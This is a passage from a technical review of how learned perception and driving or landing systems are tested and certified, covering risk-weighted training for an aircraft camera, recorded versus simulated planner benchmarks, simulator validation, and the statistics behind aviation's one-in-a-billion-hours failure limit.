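A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that both aircraft are at the same altitude, that a single detection starts a climb at 8 m/s, and that the camera has an independent 40% chance of detecting the intruder each second. The aircraft needs just over 6 seconds to climb 50 m, so the last useful detection is 7 seconds before they pass. The risk that a miss adds is the chance that all later useful detections fail too:

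| Time before passing | Added risk of a near collision from a miss |
|---|---|
| 17 s | 0.6% |
| 12 s | 8% |
| 8 s | 60% |
| 7 s | 100% |
| 6 s or less | 0% |

The last row is zero because the near collision happens whether or not the camera detects the intruder. The emergency-brake study made a similar distinction with its region of uncertainty, but here each error has a numerical weight. Unlike the distance-based scores for car detectors, this weight also depends on the controller and the aircraft's motion.

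Corso and colleagues used the risk in two ways. They added it to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network avoids the costliest errors. They also generated more training images of the states in which accurate perception matters most. Each network trained on 10,000 simulated images, and they tested it in 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near collision if the aircraft did nothing:

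| Training | Precision | Recall | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 0.38 | baseline |
| Risk added to training objective | 0.82 | 0.37 | slightly fewer |
| Images chosen by risk | 0.77 | 0.39 | 33% fewer |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.39 | 37% fewer |

Near collisions fell by more than a third, although recall rose by only one percentage point. The risk-trained network detected intruders at more useful times. It did not just report aircraft more readily, since that would have lowered precision.

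The error model may be wrong, so the method can also give more weight to the worst outcomes. Too much pessimism makes the method less effective, because if the calculation assumes that every later detection will fail, accurate perception now seems to make no difference. In one test, standard training kept a simulated pendulum upright for an average of 234 out of 500 steps. Adding the risk term raised this to 492 at the best setting, but to only 391 at the most pessimistic.

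The 37% figure comes from simulated encounters that were all close to head-on, with both aircraft flying straight until the system intervened, and from only three networks trained with each method, so it doesn't estimate the effect on real collision rates. The method also assumes that perception doesn't depend on earlier frames, which rules out most tracking. After the camera detects an intruder, the simulated aircraft gets the rest of the information by interrogating the intruder's transponder. Gliders and ultralights, which are among the aircraft for which a camera would be most useful, may not carry one.

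### From an accepted risk to a camera requirement

The same kind of simulation can produce a specification for the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, describe a camera by three numbers: its horizontal field of view, and two numbers *y*₀ and *x*₀ that determine how its detection probability falls with distance *r*:

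P(detect) = *y*₀ × (1 − *r*/*x*₀), for distances from 200 to 1,000 m

For example, if *y*₀ = 1 and *x*₀ = 2,000 m, the camera detects an intruder 75% of the time at 500 m and 50% at 1,000 m. In the model, the camera detects nothing closer than 200 m or farther than 1,000 m.

The goal is to find every combination of the three numbers that keeps the probability of a near collision below a chosen limit. Simulating 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations would take about 35 million runs. To reduce the number of runs, Katz and colleagues use each result as partial evidence about similar cameras and concentrate the runs on combinations that could still be safe. They accept a combination only with at least 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. A manufacturer could then compare a camera's measured performance with the accepted combinations, and trade a wider field of view against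 better detection at long range.

The study's limit allowed near collisions in up to 30% of encounters that would all have ended in one without the system. That reduces the risk by a factor of just over 3, compared with about 8 for TCAS, although the two figures come from different sets of encounters. A stricter limit would need better cameras and more simulation. The three numbers also don't measure how long a run of misses lasts.

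## Learned driving planners: scores on recordings and results when driving

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which learned to copy a table, a learned driving planner usually learns to copy human drivers. Developers train it on recordings of human driving and then test it on other recordings. At each recorded moment, the planner receives the camera images or a list of surrounding objects and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The traditional score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

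In open-loop evaluation, the next input comes from the place the human driver reached, however bad the planner's path is, so errors never build up.

### A drift of five centimetres

Suppose a planner steers 5 cm too far left at every step, with ten steps a second. On a recording, its error is 5 cm at every step, which looks excellent. When the planner drives, the second step begins 5 cm left of the human's path, the third 10 cm, and so on. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it reaches the lane marking after 17 steps, or 1.7 s.

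A good planner would notice that the car was off centre and steer back. Suppose that it removes a fixed share *c* of the existing offset at each step:

next offset = (1 − *c*) × offset + 5 cm

The offset then levels off at 5 cm divided by *c*. If *c* is 10%, the car settles 50 cm from the centre and stays in its lane. If *c* is 5%, the offset grows toward 100 cm, and the car crosses the lane marking after about 3.7 s. The offset is always zero in the recording, so the test can't measure *c*, and both planners score exactly 5 cm.

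### The first comparisons

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a network's score on recordings predicts its driving. They trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the simulator CARLA. Each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data. They then compared the share of trips completed with the average squared steering error on recordings.

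The correlation between steering error and trips completed was only 0.39 in magnitude among the half of the networks with the smallest errors, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in trips completed among these networks. Two networks in the published results had the same error, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%.

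Better recordings helped more than better formulas. Adding images from two side cameras, which pointed 30° left and right, raised the correlation to 0.77. A side image resembles what the forward camera would show if the car had turned off course, so the correct response is to steer back. The test therefore measures something like *c*. With the forward camera alone, the best formula counted only whether the network chose left, right or straight on, and it reached a correlation of 0.65.

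Codevilla and colleagues also explain that random errors to the left and right mostly cancel out, while a steady bias leads to a crash. They tried adding up errors over consecutive steps to detect such a bias, but this did not improve the correlation.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that the two kinds of score could even favour opposite planners. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives planners the true positions of surrounding objects, so perception errors played no part. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

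| Planner | Type | Score on recordings | Score when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

The three planners with the highest scores on recordings had the worst results when driving. PDM-Open came first on recordings although it receives no information about other vehicles, only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. In one scenario, it predicted the human driver's lane correctly, but small errors built up until the car left the road. IDM drove safely but chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its score on recordings.

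The driving scores may somewhat favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to IDM's. This similarity explains little here, because IDM scored 76 and PDM-Closed 93 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula much like the one that computes the driving score.

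Dauner and colleagues then built a planner that takes the first two seconds of its path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to adjust the rest. It matched PDM-Closed's driving score of 92 and doubled the recording score from 42 to 84. The simulated car acts only on the first two seconds of the path, so the whole improvement came from the part it never follows.

The recordings can also be too easy. nuScenes, the collection of drives used in the PointPillars study, became a common test for planners that start from camera images. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, matched such planners with a simple network that used no images at all. Their network did receive the human driver's past path, which arguably gave part of the answer away. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop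 End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed that input. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners that also receive the car's motion:

| Planner | Average distance from human path | Paths that hit an obstacle | Paths that cross the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
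| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, which receives no camera images, does about as well as the other planners on the two usual measures (the first two columns of figures). This is mainly because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, where continuing as before is nearly always right. On the measure that Li and colleagues added (the last column), Ego-MLP leaves the road almost twice as often as UniAD.

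*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) disputes the conclusion that open-loop tests are meaningless. It attributes that conclusion to the choice of test data and measures, and adds that the tests are fast. Later benchmarks tested this argument.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that still uses recordings but doesn't reward a planner for resembling the human driver. It simulates the car following the planned path for four seconds, and computes:

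score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term is between 0 and 1, and leaving the road makes the whole score zero. The planner still plans only once, and the other vehicles replay their recorded paths. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with measures borrowed from simulation.

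Its successor, NAVSIM v2, adds a second stage. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have captured from about a dozen other positions, up to 2 m to either side of the human's path. The planner also plans from these positions, and the plans from positions closest to where its first path ended count most. Because the team renders the images in advance, a scene needs about 13 plans instead of the 80 in a full simulation.

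Four of the current benchmarks close the loop to different degrees:

| Benchmark | Images | Does the planner's path affect its next input? | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | recorded | no | replay the recording |
| NAVSIM v2 | recorded, then rendered | once, approximately | react by a simple rule |
| Bench2Drive | computer graphics (CARLA) | yes | react |
| AlpaSim 2026 challenge | rendered from recordings | yes | replay the recording |

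The second stage of NAVSIM v2 exposes weaknesses that the first does not. DrivoR, a planner introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026), came close to human level on NAVSIM v1. On the v2 leaderboard of March 2026, which uses harder scenes, it scored 94.8 for lane keeping from the recorded positions in the first stage, but 56.0 from the displaced positions in the second. It was much less reliable at returning to its lane than at staying in it.

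Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners in nuPlan and found a correlation of 0.89 between the two-stage score and the score when driving. The correlation was 0.83 with a single stage and almost zero for the older distance measures. The planners received true positions instead of images, so the comparison does not show how well the rendered images predict driving. The team makes no claim about performance in real vehicles.

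Published results for camera-based planners look similar. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected the scores of eight planners on NAVSIM v1 and on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes. The rankings had a correlation of 0.90, although with so few planners the true value could be as low as about 0.5. They found no significant correlation for distance from the human path in another set of seven planners.

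NAVSIM's collision term correlated less strongly with the Bench2Drive score than NAVSIM's overall score did, at only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight planners on recordings but came fifth when driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, for which Bench2Drive deducts points, but that explanation fits their data poorly. They used a version of the benchmark that reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on the recordings than two planners that beat it when driving.

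The Bench2Drive score is a rough measure of safety. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes its route scores 50 if it hits a pedestrian and 49 if it runs two red lights.

Other recent evidence suggests that scores on recordings predict driving less well. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of one planner on longer CARLA routes with more traffic. The two formulas that Codevilla and colleagues had found best had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new formula, which gives more weight to errors on images where the network is unsure, reached 0.69. On a small remote-controlled car, the new formula was again the best predictor in staged scenes, but on longer outdoor routes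 a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted the driving score better.

By contrast, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that errors on recordings and failures in simulation fell together as one planner was made larger. It concludes that scores on recordings can be a good proxy for results when driving, and notes that studies with the opposite result compared different models. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement, because larger versions of one design tend to improve at everything, including recovery from their own errors, while different designs can have the same recording score and recover very differently. The variants that Aich and colleagues tested did share a design, but the team had weakened some of them by switching off 10% to 30% of their units at random.

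A developer can therefore reasonably use recordings to track one planner's progress. Recordings are much less reliable for choosing between designs, and the developer cannot infer how often a planner will crash even from a correlation of 0.9 between average scores.

### Networks with no interface to test

Error models and perception contracts depend on an interface where perception passes an estimate to the rest of the system. An end-to-end driving network, which is trained as a whole to turn camera images into a path or a steering command, may not have one. Its layers pass along long lists of numbers that have no defined true values. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2018 that testing by parts doesn't apply to such a network.

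UniAD and VAD output detected objects and a map as well as a path. A tester could score the objects and map, but the path may not depend on them. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they changed the speed input instead, the paths changed a great deal, and a speed of 100 m/s produced absurd ones. An error model of VAD's detections would therefore have described outputs that had almost no effect on the planned path, at least on the mostly straight roads in this test.

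The experiment suggests testing any claimed interface by corrupting the intermediate output and checking whether the path changes. In a conventional system like Apollo, the path changes because the planner has no other information about the road.

*FlowSim* (2026) trains a second network to predict how the driving network's internal numbers will change as the scene changes, and feeds the prediction to the planning layers without rendering any images. The planning layers then perform about as well as they do with rendered images, or better. Simulation takes less computation this way, but an engineer still can't interpret the internal numbers or write a requirement for them. A new version of the driving network would presumably also need a new predictor.

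### Testing only the whole

One response is to test the complete car instead of looking for an interface. The requirement concerns the complete car anyway, and such a test covers faults in how parts work together, like the deleted tracking history in Tempe. It also doesn't restrict how developers build the network. But it is hard to find enough dangerous situations, so developers have turned to learned simulators.

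Some simulators reconstruct a recorded scene and render it from new positions, but the images are realistic only near the original path. According to *Argus* (2026), AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, therefore keeps the car within 4 m of that path, and its reconstructed scenes last about 20 seconds or less. NVIDIA argues that such simulators depend too much on what the cameras happened to capture. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes the company's alternative, a world model, which is a network that generates the next camera images from the preceding ones and the car's actions. It can replace the renderer in AlpaSim.

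Waymo (2026) introduced its own world model in February and says that simulating rare situations prepares its software before it meets them on the road. By then, the company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver and billions of miles in simulation, according to a statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026). These figures show how much testing a simulator allows, but they are not evidence that the simulated results are correct.

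### Keeping a part that people can inspect

In addition to testing the whole system, Waymo uses a separate validation layer in the car to check each path its learned planner generates, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The design also includes a compact, explicit description of the world around the car, alongside the network's internal numbers.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for the AlpaSim challenge that uses a similar arrangement. An end-to-end network proposes several paths. An object detector and a map of the drivable area then rule out any that would probably cause a collision or leave the road.

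With a filter like this, the system again has a component whose job can be specified. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the filter may let through a path that hits them, so testers can again ask which misses matter and how long they last. They can also check the filter without knowing how the planner works, and reuse most of that work when developers retrain the planner. When a simulated car crashes, testers can tell from the record whether the filter had the correct objects.

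The filter can reject a good path because of an object that isn't there, and a car with no acceptable path left must do something else, such as brake. The filter also adds less protection than it seems to if it shares cameras or network layers with the planner, since glare could then cause errors in both at once. It can only enforce what its description of the world includes. For example, a filter given only a list of objects and road edges would not have required a Waymo car to stay stopped for a school bus.

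A developer doesn't have to choose between these arguments, and can test the whole car in simulation while still keeping a filter. The disagreement is about how far simulated results can be trusted without the filter, which depends on how closely the simulator matches the world.

### Comparing simulated and real drives

A learned simulator is another learned component, and nobody can specify the correct image for every situation, so developers validate it by comparing it with reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of this work, makes the comparison separately for scenes, sensing and control. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi (2025) compares a small vehicle with its digital copy, separating differences in perception, vehicle movement and overall behaviour.

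The most direct evidence for full-sized cars comes from NVIDIA's *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared real drives through 138 intersections and 75 stretches of curved road with runs of the same driving software in reconstructions of those scenes. The real and simulated values correlated above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane's centre.

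They use such pairs to correct results from further simulations. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated real average = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

If the simulator's results are consistently half a metre too optimistic, the second term removes the error. For distances at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives would have. The benefit depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. In a test with a four-legged robot, that correlation was only 0.07, and the extra simulations were almost useless until the team trained a network to correct them.

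The driving comparison is an easy test for the simulator, because the same software in the same scene will probably take nearly the same path, which is where a reconstruction is most accurate. New software that drives differently would take the simulated car further from the recording. Luo and colleagues also note that their method estimates averages, not rare failures. The average closest distance at intersections was about 10 m, but we can learn little from that about the rare drives that end in a collision.

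*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a planner from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, in the company's world model and in real vehicles. The two rankings of the versions matched for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. If the match was exact, the probability of it happening by chance was 1 in 720 for each measure, so the world model can probably distinguish better versions from worse ones. It could still rank them correctly while showing half as many late brakings as really happen.

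A simulator's accuracy can also vary greatly from one quantity to another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real runs of a car performing manoeuvres such as a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins to face forwards. The path had a similar shape in both, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and about a tenth of the real body roll. The simulated car reached 12.8 m/s and the real one 5.6 m/s. This difference could account for a factor of about five in the acceleration, but not for the lower roll, since a faster car should lean more.

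Errors in the simulator can also look like errors in the planner. *RECAST* (2026) ran one planner with several methods of drawing the other vehicles, and the driving results changed with the method. *AETHER* (2026) found that simulations in which traffic replays a recording systematically count collisions as the planner's fault when it did not cause them. For example, if the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps following its recorded path and hits the planner's car.

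A simulator can match the real failure rate and still produce different failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which studies world models for robots, argues that matching success rates is not enough. It also checks whether a robot fails in the same ways, at the same stage of the task and under the same conditions as in the reference environment. If a driving simulator produced the right number of crashes, but in rain, while the real ones happen at dusk, fixing the simulated crashes would not make the car safer.

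All of these checks need a real drive, or at least a trusted reference, for comparison. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's world model can explore "situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". Simulating such situations is the main reason to build a world model, but validation is weakest for them because there are no recordings to compare against. Engineers can check the simulator's accuracy in common situations and stage a few rare ones on a test track, as Fremont and colleagues did with a pedestrian dummy. For the rest, they have to assume that the simulator is still accurate. This assumption is riskiest if the simulator and the planner learned from the same recordings, since they may both be wrong about situations missing from those recordings.

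## Camera-based landing and the failure rates aviation requires

Simulators are least trustworthy for rare failures, and civil aviation requires some failures to be extremely rare. On a large airliner, each kind of failure that would probably cause the loss of the aircraft may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If an airliner landed by camera, its perception network would have to meet that limit.

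### One failure in a billion hours

US guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) convert this requirement into a rate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Together, all the aircraft of a modern type make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. A billion such flights take 1.5 billion hours, so one failure in that time is a rate of a little less than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

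Regulators originally derived the same figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, from accident rates. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, a round number they had not reached by counting, and allotted each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

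Less severe failures have looser limits, about 10⁻⁷ per hour for "hazardous" ones and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. The limits for small private aircraft are looser too.

### From the aircraft to the network

Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, has worked with two regulators on how a neural network could meet such requirements. Its first joint study with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined neural networks in aviation generally and used a landing system as its example, according to EASA. A second study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, followed in 2021 and was most recently updated in 2024 (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). A report by Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the landing system in the most detail.

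The studies with EASA extend the usual process for developing aircraft software. Engineers normally refine the requirements step by step into code, then test from the code back up to the requirements, a process drawn as a V. The extended process is drawn as a W. Between the requirements and the final tests, developers must also collect data that match the requirements, train the network, test it on data set aside for testing, and test it again on the aircraft's own hardware.

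The landing system works in four steps:

1. A network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image.
2. A group of four networks receives a small picture of the runway and estimates six quantities that describe its shape in the image, with an uncertainty for each.
3. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width, from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.
4. A conventional filter combines successive positions, so one bad frame has little effect.

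Daedalean and the FAA then list what could go wrong and how severe each failure would be. They do this once for a system that only displays guidance to a pilot in clear daylight, and once for an aircraft that lands itself:

| Failure | Pilot lands with guidance | Aircraft lands itself |
|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected | minor | minor |
| Guidance lost without warning | minor | hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, but the system detects it | minor | minor |
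| Guidance wrong without warning | major | catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | major | catastrophic |

Under the airliner limits, removing the pilot makes the requirement on undetected wrong guidance 10,000 times stricter, even if the network is identical in both columns.

How severe a failure would be is a matter of judgement. In its guidance paper on machine learning, EASA considers failures of the same advisory display as severe as "hazardous", while the highest severity in the FAA report is "major". The permitted rate for hazardous failures is 100 times lower. The classification presumably depends on how reliably a pilot looking out of the window would notice that the guidance was wrong.

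Daedalean and the FAA require an independent cross-check on the guidance for the aircraft that lands itself. For example, if the guidance goes wrong at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and the cross-check misses at most one in 10,000 of those errors, undetected wrong guidance occurs at most 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

The allowance of 10⁻⁵ per hour has to cover every cause of wrong guidance. Besides errors by the network, the system may lock onto the wrong runway, the pilot may select the wrong one, or the database may contain the wrong dimensions. If five causes share the allowance equally, the network gets 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. On one test flight, the guidance was slightly wrong because the runway database contained incorrect data. On another, the guidance dropped out temporarily during two approaches.

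The last and hardest step is converting the failure rate per hour into one per image. At 6 frames a second, the camera takes 21,600 images in an hour. If every wrong image counted as a failure, the network could be wrong only once in about 10 billion images. The filter makes such accuracy unnecessary, so the system's requirements cover longer periods, such as the probability of missing a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. Engineers then have to work out which sequences of network errors the filter cannot compensate for, as Salay and colleagues did for a braking car.

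The sample requirements that Daedalean and the FAA publish for the group of four networks don't include such a result. They specify when the software must identify a runway, for example at a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles and within a range of brightness and contrast, but not how often it may fail.

### What failure-free tests can support

If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

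| Test without any failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 11,108 independent images | 2.7 in 10,000 images |
| 1 million independent images | 3 in a million images |
| 46 flight hours | 1 in 15 hours |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion hours |

The first row uses the number of images that Boeing supplied for TaxiNet, the taxiing network. The figure of 2.7 in 10,000 is the lowest failure rate that a test of that size could have shown for any network. It is not TaxiNet's own result, since TaxiNet made thousands of errors on those images.

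The second and third rows describe the same test. Daedalean and the FAA calculate that collecting a million images takes 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. The number of images does not affect the bound per hour. At 30 frames a second, 46 hours would give five million images, but the bound would still be one failure in 15 hours.

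Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at about 115,000 years by a more lenient standard, under which a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *n*. They point out that this would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies on test. A single failure would raise the 95% requirement from 3 to about 4.7 billion hours, assuming that nobody changed the system afterwards.

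Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the confidence needed to approve an airliner comes mainly from examining how engineers designed and built its systems, with testing in a supporting role. If this examination makes us 95% confident that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without failure are good evidence that it will run for another 10*n* without one. A new system doesn't need evidence for its whole service life at once. If the first aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough to start with, and each year's experience then provides evidence for the next.

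This reasoning depends on the initial 95% confidence. Engineers can justify that confidence for a conventional program by checking why each part works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that someone can check. Without it, all confidence in the network has to come from tests.

The statistical guarantees in the EASA studies don't fill this gap because, as Cima and colleagues state them, they limit a network's average error on new images, whereas a catastrophic landing would come from an extreme error. One could try to estimate the probability of extreme errors from the average by assuming that errors follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion error is about six standard deviations from the mean, but the largest error in a million images is typically about five. The estimate would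 therefore depend on errors larger than any in the data also following the curve. Daedalean and the FAA found that the landing network's errors approximately followed a bell curve, with departures mostly at the extremes.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent trials. Two frames taken a sixth of a second apart show the same runway in the same light through the same lens, so the second adds very little information.

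Assuming that errors are independent can make a mediocre network look good enough for an airliner. Suppose that the network is wrong in 1% of frames, and that the filter fails only if seven frames in a row are wrong, which takes just over a second. If errors were independent, this would happen 0.01⁷ × 21,600 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, well within the limit for catastrophic failures. A few thousand images are enough to measure an error rate of 1%, so a few minutes of recording would seem to replace three billion hours of testing. But if each wrong frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same 1% error rate produces a run of seven between one and two times an hour.

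Like Salay and colleagues, Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a filter can remove, from errors that persist as long as their cause does. One such cause is a condition that the training data barely covered. To find persistent errors, Cima and colleagues recommend checking the average error separately for different operating conditions, much as Watson and colleagues did with TaxiNet's bright and dark images.

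The team collected landing images at 14 airports and held some back for checking. They chose part of this set at random, and warn that some of those images may have been taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. For a harder test, they also held back whole landings and a few whole runways. On one runway, the errors were consistently biased and would have shifted the estimated glide path up or down. Daedalean and the FAA think the most likely reason was a lack of training data, and they left this runway out of their main error statistics because it would have skewed the later analysis.

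A filter can't remove a bias like this, because averaging a hundred frames with the same error gives the same error. Estimating how many runways have the problem requires counting runways, not images. Even if all 14 airports had been new to the network and none had shown a bias, up to about one airport in five could still have one, at 95% confidence.

The report doesn't claim to establish the system's failure rate. The system was still in its design phase, so the team did not collect the separate test set that the W-shaped process requires. The team also writes that its data are not complete enough, with too few images in bad weather and none of runways wider than 50 m.

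### Why two networks may fail together

If no single network can be shown to be good enough, an obvious remedy is to use several. The National Academies compare a 2019 image classifier, which was wrong on 3.0% of ImageNet images, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ for a safety-critical system. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone can't close this gap, and suggest adding fault detection or sensors such as radar and lidar that work when the camera fails. The comparison is loose, since the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour, but a better classifier today would not change the conclusion. Redundancy is attractive because six classifiers that were each wrong 3% of the time, independently, would all be wrong on fewer than one image in a billion.

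How often both systems fail together again depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose that two perception systems each fail in one landing in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one landing in 100 million. If 1% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, such as glare on the runway, both fail together in about one landing in a million.

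Showing that the two systems rarely fail together takes a lot of data. For the pair's failure rate to come close to one in 100 million landings, the second system can share no more than about one in 10,000 of the first system's failures. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this would take 30,000 failures of the first system, with the second working each time. At one failure per 10,000 landings, that means 300 million landings, the same number needed to test the pair directly. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise call validating independence a variant of the problem of assurance by testing.

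They also see little reason to expect independence, because some situations are hard for any perception system. Their example is a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi. They doubt that any test set would have included this. Two networks trained by separate teams could both fail in such a case, and would be more likely to if they had learned from the same images.

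The four networks in the landing system have even more in common, since they share a design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. Daedalean uses them to estimate uncertainty, because disagreement between them suggests an unfamiliar image, and does not count them as independent safeguards. All four receive the same small picture, so if the first network picks out a road instead of a runway, they will all measure the road.

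Redundancy can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of different perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but it is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular combination is.

### Guarding the network with simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby instead favour guarding the network with a simpler part that engineers can check in the conventional way. For example, a neural network may control a drone that must stay within a set area. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is about to leave, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back, however badly the network behaves.

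Suppose a guard misses at most one in a million of the learned part's dangerous errors. The learned part can then make a dangerous error in one landing in 1,000, and at most one landing in a billion will have a dangerous error that gets past the guard. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent landings without a dangerous error from the learned part would support the one-in-1,000 rate, so that rate is practical to test.

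The aircraft would still have to abort up to one landing in 1,000, plus any that the guard stopped by mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest a layer in between, which may use learned perception of its own. They compare this to a nuclear power station, where a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe bounds so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. The middle layer needs only modest evidence, because the plant's safety depends on the shutdown system.

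Cima and colleagues are more sceptical about guards, and give several reasons:

- There may be no simple safe action. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a standstill, but that may be dangerous on an active runway.
- Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. If the guard has to be as complex as the network, it would be better to put that effort into the network.
- Switching between the two adds interactions that can make the whole system less safe.
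- Even a perfect guard only detects failures, and doesn't ensure that the system does its job.

They conclude that the network, its filter and the check for unfamiliar images should together meet a high standard, and that adding an outside monitor should not lower that standard. About half of the team worked for Daedalean, whose products depend on regulators accepting evidence about networks, but the objections can be judged on their merits.

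Some of them apply more strongly to landing than others. An aircraft usually has a safe action available, because it can break off the approach and climb away. The FAA report's table therefore lists wrong guidance as only a minor failure if the system detects it and the aircraft has another way to land.

Detecting the error is harder. The landing system uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is where the network is meant to work. A guard could use the same sources, which glare does not affect, to catch large errors. But one of the main reasons to land by camera is that satellite signals may be jammed or unavailable, and the aircraft would then lose this guard when it needed it most. A guard that took the runway's position from the landing system's database could also share that database's errors, and the test flights have shown that the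 database can be wrong.

The problem is worse for cars, because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians also needs perception, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. The conventional guards they have in mind, such as simple emergency braking, can be checked, but they act late and abruptly and cover only some kinds of accident.

In practice, both groups want the learned part to do as little as possible. Daedalean's networks look at single images and leave everything that involves time to conventional software. The groups disagree about how much a safety argument may rely on the network. If a trustworthy guard exists, relying on it is clearly easier to justify, because a few thousand landings can support the rest of the argument. Without one, no practical amount of testing can justify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and keeping the pilot is the realistic option.

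### Aviation standards for learned components

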